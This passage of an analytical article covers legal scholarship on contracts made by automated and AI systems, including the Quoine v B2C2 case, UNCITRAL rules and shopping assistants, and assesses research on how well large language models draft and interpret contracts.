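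The trial judge had found that he did not. Boonen had thought such trades unlikely and had earlier lowered the fallback from 50 bitcoin to 10. The majority accepted the judge's finding and added that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim, though it lost a separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for it.

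In *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess* (2019), a comment on the trial decision, Mik and Kelvin Low had criticised the focus on the programmer. They argued that no programmer can know about a mistake that someone else will make later, so the test makes it practically impossible to prove knowledge against anyone who uses a program. They used the facts of *Chwee Kin Keong*, Singapore's early case on internet mistakes, in which a shop's website offered a S$3,854 laser printer for S$66. The buyers were people, so a court could examine what they knew. If a person had made the pricing mistake and a program had placed the orders, the seller would have had almost no chance of escaping the contracts. Mik and Low preferred a test that the trial judge had dismissed, based on what the parties would have known if they had met in person to make the trade. They argued that people who automate their contracts give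 up the right to know when one is formed, but should not gain immunity from the law of mistake.

The appeal judges responded to them by name, saying that a programmer does not have to foresee the exact mistake. It is enough to foresee that kind of mistake and design the program to exploit it. The rule can also apply to someone who discovers the problem later and leaves the program running. But the majority also found the imagined meeting "wholly artificial", since the traders had chosen a way of dealing that gave them no final chance to check the terms.

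Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, came close to Mik and Low's position and would have reversed the trades. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. The answer seemed obvious to him, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

The decision supports Mik on contract formation, and the majority shared her view that courts could adapt existing law. They rejected her argument about mistake, but Mik and Low's test suits AI systems better than the majority's. Under it, a court looks at the output, an absurd price, and considers what a person would have made of it. The majority's test depends on a programmer who decided in advance what the program would do, but the developers of a system that learns may never have thought about the price of ether or kettles. The trial judge expected the law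 to develop when it had to deal with a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own". The disadvantage of Mik and Low's test is that a trader whose program strikes an unusually good bargain cannot be sure of keeping it.

### Whether autonomous systems need new rules

Vincent Ooi, a lecturer at Mik's former law school in Singapore, doubted that the objective theory could cover these systems without some extension. In *Contracts Formed by Software*, Ooi distinguished "passive" software, such as an email program, which relays a person's decisions, from "active" software, such as the kettle-buying assistant, which determines whether to contract and on what terms. The assistant's user has shown no intention about the specific terms, so on a strict view there may be no contract.

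Ooi rejected the theory that software is a mere tool, because it would bind users to every malfunction. He also rejected treating software as an agent. He proposed instead that people should be able to agree in advance to any contract their software makes within set limits. If the software made an error, the other party could still rely on the software's statement unless they had reason to believe something had gone wrong.

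Mik's emphasis on output sounds like the theory that Ooi found too harsh. But Mik and Low would also release a party whose mistake the other side should have noticed, so the two approaches would often produce the same result. If the assistant ignored its £40 limit and bought a £90 kettle at the normal price, the shop would have no reason to suspect an error, and the customer would have to pay under either approach.

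Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency*, sees a bigger break with the past. Electronic contracting raised a question of form, whether messages on a screen could serve the same purpose as paper. She cites Mik's 2011 article on this question as an argument against replacing the existing rules. She thinks automated contracting raises a question of substance, because the system now makes the decision. The 2005 UN convention already provides that a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. But UNCITRAL assumed in its explanatory note that programmers' settings determined the system's behaviour, which is no longer a safe assumption.

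UNCITRAL returned to the subject in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation. It covers automated systems at every stage of a contract, from negotiation to termination, and defines them as computer systems that can act without a person needing to review or intervene. The definition is broad enough to include AI. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell supports recognising automated contracts in this way, and argues that the parties should not have to agree to automation beforehand. It is unclear from Mik's profile whether her expert group had any part in the Model Law.

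Both scholars would uphold the contract for the kettle, but they disagree about whether the law needs to say so expressly. This may be partly because Mik limits her claim to the common law, while Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell writes about contract law more widely, including legal traditions that may place more weight on human consent. Zhai sides with Mik in *Autonomous systems*, which examines the legal status of autonomous systems, the validity of their contracts and their unexpected outputs, and concludes that none of these requires a special legal regime.

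### Shopping assistants in 2026

Consumers now use AI assistants to buy things, and Mik's answer works for the question of whether these purchases create contracts. The shop receives an order from the customer's account and can reasonably treat it as the customer's. The European Law Institute, a body that proposes legal reforms, starts from a similar principle in its draft rules on digital assistants. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell reports that the rules would attribute the assistant's actions to the consumer and keep consumer protection law in force.

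Errors are more difficult. An assistant might order forty kettles for a small flat, and the shop's software might accept the order. A test based on the knowledge of the software's programmer would probably hold the customer to the purchase, because the programmer never considered the possibility. Under Mik and Low's test, a court could ask whether a shopkeeper who saw the order would have realised that it was a mistake. Neither test would help a customer whose assistant bought one unsuitable kettle at a fair price, though EU consumers could still use their statutory right of withdrawal.

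Consumers also have less control than the trading firms in *Quoine*, which wrote or chose their own software. A 2018 post on Oxford Law Blogs argued that consumers should not face the same standards as companies when algorithms make their contracts, partly because they cannot control the terms. Mik's 2016 warning about businesses that steer consumers' choices supports this view, since a business could now try to steer the assistant instead. But an assistant that compares every offer and rejects unfair terms could undo some of the influence she described.

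Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell considers a rule requiring providers to let consumers set an assistant's main buying criteria and switch off its ability to make purchases. She suggests that if a provider ignored the rule, a court might treat that as a reason not to attribute the purchase to the consumer. The court would then have to examine how the assistant reached its decision, which Mik says is generally unnecessary in contract law.

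## Research on language models in legal work, 2024 to 2026

While writing about contracts that AI systems conclude, Mik also began to ask whether AI could do lawyers' work. The Chinese University of Hong Kong supported her two main papers on this question with a Direct Research Grant for a project on the limits of machine learning in automating legal tasks. Both papers are about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT, which learn from text and produce output by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

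### How a language model writes a clause

Suppose a user asks an LLM for a contract to sell a kettle, and it has so far written "The seller shall deliver the goods within fourteen". The model calculates a probability for every word that might come next. "Days" might get 90%, "business" 6% and an unrelated word almost nothing. The model adds "days", or occasionally a less likely word if its settings allow some variety, and repeats the calculation for the next word.

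Mik writes the probability of word n, given all the words before it, as P(wn | w1...wn−1). Here "days" is the ninth word, so the model calculates P(w9 | w1...w8). The earlier words also include the user's instructions (the prompt), so a request for delivery within two days would change the probabilities.

Developers train the model by having it predict words in vast amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. They then refine it with worked examples and people's ratings of its answers. The parameters no longer change when someone later uses the model. Even if the training text included millions of contracts, the model's only information about this particular sale comes from the prompt or a connected source. Mik considered this limitation very important because English courts interpret a contract in light of the background facts that the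 parties knew when they made it.

She also argued that a model writing one word at a time cannot plan a document or go back to correct it, so a later clause may contradict an earlier one. This fairly describes a single pass through a document, but a user can give the model its finished draft and ask it to find and fix the contradictions.

### "Caveat Lector"

In *Caveat Lector* ("reader beware"), Mik (2024) warned lawyers against treating the fluent output of LLMs as legal reasoning. She distinguished between knowing the patterns of a language and using it to achieve something, as lawyers do when they write to allocate risks, advise clients or win arguments. She thought LLMs were capable only of the first.

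According to Mik, what a language model "knows" depends on how often a statement appears in its training text, not on whether the statement is true. If that text included enough statements that contracts require *mens rea*, the guilty mind of criminal law, the model would probably repeat the mistake. It also could not determine whether the premises of an argument were true. If it were given the premises that pigs fly when it rains and that it is raining, it might conclude that pigs are flying.

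Models also "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false statements. Mik cited a study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2 hallucinated in 69% to 88% of their answers to questions about randomly selected US federal cases. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about the models lawyers use now. Such errors are at least easy to check, since a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. Mik was more concerned about questions on which competent lawyers disagree, such as how best to structure a company. These may have no single correct answer to compare with the model's, and only an experienced lawyer may notice that its advice is outside the range of reasonable views.

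Mik's argument about trust does not depend on old error rates. People may rely on a system that is right 80% of the time and distrust one that is right 90% of the time if the less accurate system's mistakes are harder to spot. People without legal training are the least able to spot such mistakes, so she rejected the hope that LLMs would give everyone access to legal help.

Mik was also unimpressed that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had passed the American bar exam. OpenAI had not shown that the questions were absent from the training data, and the exam tested contract law with multiple-choice questions rather than by asking the model to draft or interpret a contract.

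Mik accepted that other forms of machine learning were useful for legal research and predicting judgments. In an interview with Law360, a legal news service, she said that LLMs connected to a reliable knowledge base could improve "basic" legal question answering, provided someone reviewed every output.

### "Contractual Deepfakes"

In *Contractual Deepfakes*, Mik (2026) narrowed her focus from legal work in general to drafting. She uses the term "contractual deepfake" for a document that looks like a contract but may not work as one.

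Mik began by distinguishing an agreement from the document that records it. The parties' rights come from their agreement, which usually does not need to be written down, and a document such as an unsigned template can exist without any agreement. A program that produces contractual language has therefore not necessarily recorded anyone's deal. But under the objective theory of contract, people who sign such a document are normally bound by it, whether a lawyer or an LLM wrote it.

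Mik's test was whether an LLM could produce a "viable contract", one that fits the parties' transaction and complies with the applicable law. A contract of sale containing terms meant for a lease fails the first requirement, and an English contract that imposes an unlawful penalty fails the second. Enforceability is only the minimum. Mik conceded that LLMs can produce generic documents and that some would be enforceable, because courts tolerate imprecise wording and can fill some gaps. She also accepted that users with unlimited time, computing power and expertise could obtain viable contracts, but she thought it improbable that a model's first draft would be viable.

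Her main reason is that LLMs do not understand words, which she illustrated with a thought experiment from a 2020 article by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages, although it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. Its small talk is convincing, and so is its reply of "Cool idea!" when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented. But when she falls ill and asks for help, it has no pattern to follow, and in Mik's version it stays silent and she dies.

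Mik compares an LLM drafting a contract for the sale of coconuts to the octopus in the thought experiment. She says the LLM has learned that "coconut" appears near "milk" and "oil", but does not understand that coconuts can rot on a long voyage. The thought experiment's ending fits LLMs poorly, however, because Mik also says that they almost never refuse to answer. An octopus that behaved like an LLM would have sent the patient confident and possibly correct medical advice.

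Mik had similar doubts about models' knowledge of the law. Lawyers have written about *Dunlop*, the leading older case on contractual penalties, for more than a century, so the training text contains far more about it than about *Cavendish v Makdessi*, the modern one. A model may repeat the older law because it appears more often in that text. English consumer law also requires terms to be fair in all the circumstances, and knowing which words appear near "fair" does not show whether a particular term is fair.

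Mik argued that better training would not solve these problems, because a model trained only on excellent contracts would learn the phrases common in them but not which ones suit a given deal. She also asked why anyone would want a blend of thousands of excellent contracts instead of using one of them.

Users could instead put the facts and the relevant law in the prompt, or connect the model to an up-to-date legal database. Mik replied that small changes in a prompt can alter the result, that models may overlook details in the middle of long instructions, and that they cannot reliably choose between conflicting sources. She added that a full description of the deal might be longer than the contract. That last objection is weak, because a lawyer new to the deal needs the same facts, and the client could give the model the same emails and notes it would give the lawyer.

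### Repairing a draft or adapting a template

Parties who sign a generated document without reading it may find that it is too nonsensical to record a contract, leaving them to prove their agreement by other means. The document may also be enforceable but wrong for the deal, for example when its delivery terms suit 100 tonnes of coconuts but the sale is of an underwater cable. Or it may look sound but contain gaps and contradictions.

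English courts can repair a flawed contract by striking out an invalid provision, implying a missing term, or ordering rectification, which makes the document match what the parties actually agreed. But Mik pointed out that courts will not write the contract for the parties, so they may refuse to help if too much needs repair. Clear wording can cause more trouble than muddled wording, because a court may have to enforce unambiguous terms even if they make no commercial sense.

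The parties could avoid this by having a lawyer check the draft before they sign. Mik compared that work with the usual practice of adapting a template. A law firm's template typically comes from contracts that senior lawyers have already reviewed, so a reviewer can concentrate on the changes. A generated draft has no known source, so someone must check every line, and its polished style may discourage them from doing so. She concluded that LLMs were inadvisable for unusual transactions and pointless for simple ones, for which templates already exist.

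Mik argues that LLMs do not understand language, that they cannot reason, and that checking their drafts takes more work than it saves. The evidence differs for each claim.

### Whether models understand contracts

Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems that have learned only from text. Developers now train leading models on images too, which Mik in 2024 considered possible in theory but extremely difficult. Whether images give a model the connection to the world that she had in mind remains a philosophical question. She acknowledged that year that a practising lawyer has little reason to care whether a model understands, as long as its output is good, and her own test of a viable contract applies to the document rather than to its author's mind.

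In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well people and LLMs could infer missing contract terms. They hid a term in each of three real contracts from US court records and described a dispute that the term would settle. One dispute was over a talent agency's commission after an injured performer cancelled a show. People and LLMs saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges 59%. Six LLMs, each run twenty times, averaged 88%.

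The researchers then varied the test:

| Task for the models | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three court contracts, with the hidden term's surroundings visible | 88% |
| The same questions with the contract withheld | 68% |
| 119 other commercial contracts | 87% |
| Those of the 119 in which the term followed the usual market or legal default | 94% |
| Those of the 119 in which the term reversed the default | 60% |
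| Writing out the hidden term instead of choosing an answer, in a further set of contracts | 61% |

These results support part of Mik's account. Models do best when a term is common, and Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of their success came from general expectations about such deals. But the models also recovered 60% of the terms that reversed the default, which a system that only repeated common terms would almost never do. In the talent agency dispute, the leading models scored above 90% with the contract, while the models did barely better than chance without it. They were evidently using the contract itself, which is hard to reconcile with Mik's claim that they have no sense of context.

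Arbel and Hoffman had argued earlier that LLMs could help courts interpret contracts, a proposal that Mik opposes. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein objected that no experiment could show whether a model's interpretation was correct, because there is no accessible "ground truth" for legal meaning. Mik had made a similar point about open-ended legal questions. Hiding a term that the parties actually wrote avoids this objection, but only for that kind of term. The objection still applies when the parties disagreed or deliberately left a question open, and Arbel and Hoffman accept that the experiment provides little evidence about those cases.

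### Whether models can reason

Mik maintained in 2026 that LLMs could not reliably do multi-step reasoning beyond their training data. Much of the research she relied on tested models from 2023 to 2025, and the claim was already out of date as a general statement. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of their models had achieved a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The organisers set new problems every year, so the models could not have just repeated solutions from their training data. An earlier Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step.

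A computer can check a mathematical proof but, as Mik observed when comparing contracts with software, nobody can run a contract to see whether it works before signing it. A drafter also has to judge what the parties want and what might go wrong between them. The proofs show that AI systems can reason at length about a new problem, but not that they will judge a commercial deal well.

In one of Arbel and Hoffman's contracts, a drinks company told its supplier to expect an order for about 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. In 84 runs the models correctly answered that the company had to pay, but none of those runs identified the right price. Nearly all chose the price listed at the start of the contract, although a hidden term let the supplier charge current prices or the cost of materials and storage. Human readers did much better on the price question.

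### Whether generated drafts save work

Recovering a hidden term differs from drafting. The models in the experiment had to infer what the parties had agreed, whereas a client can tell a drafter, but a drafter has to write the whole document. If a model had to guess twenty terms and was right 87% of the time, it would get about two or three wrong, and someone would have to find the errors.

The evidence closest to Mik's claim about cost is *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues. Mik notes that AI tools improved legal professionals' performance in several litigation tasks in the trial, but that the benefit did not appear to extend to contract drafting. This supports her caution but does not show that repairing a generated draft takes longer than writing one, and the trial predates the current models. Mik gives no timings or costs of her own and accepts that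 the work of prompting, reviewing and amending is hard to quantify.

Her comparison is most convincing for a law firm with a good template. But a lawyer there could choose the template, ask an LLM to adapt it, and use ordinary comparison software to see every change. This would save some typing while keeping the known origin and visible amendments that she values in templates. She treats generating and customising mainly as alternatives and does not assess this combination.

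Williams (2025) examined contracts that an AI system writes entirely from a user's request, such as one to sell a used car, and had GPT-4 draft examples including an employment agreement and a residential lease. A private seller without a lawyer has no law firm's template to adapt and might otherwise download a form from the internet or write nothing down. Mik would prefer the existing form to a generated contract, but the seller may be unable to judge either document, and a form written for another country could be just as unsuitable.
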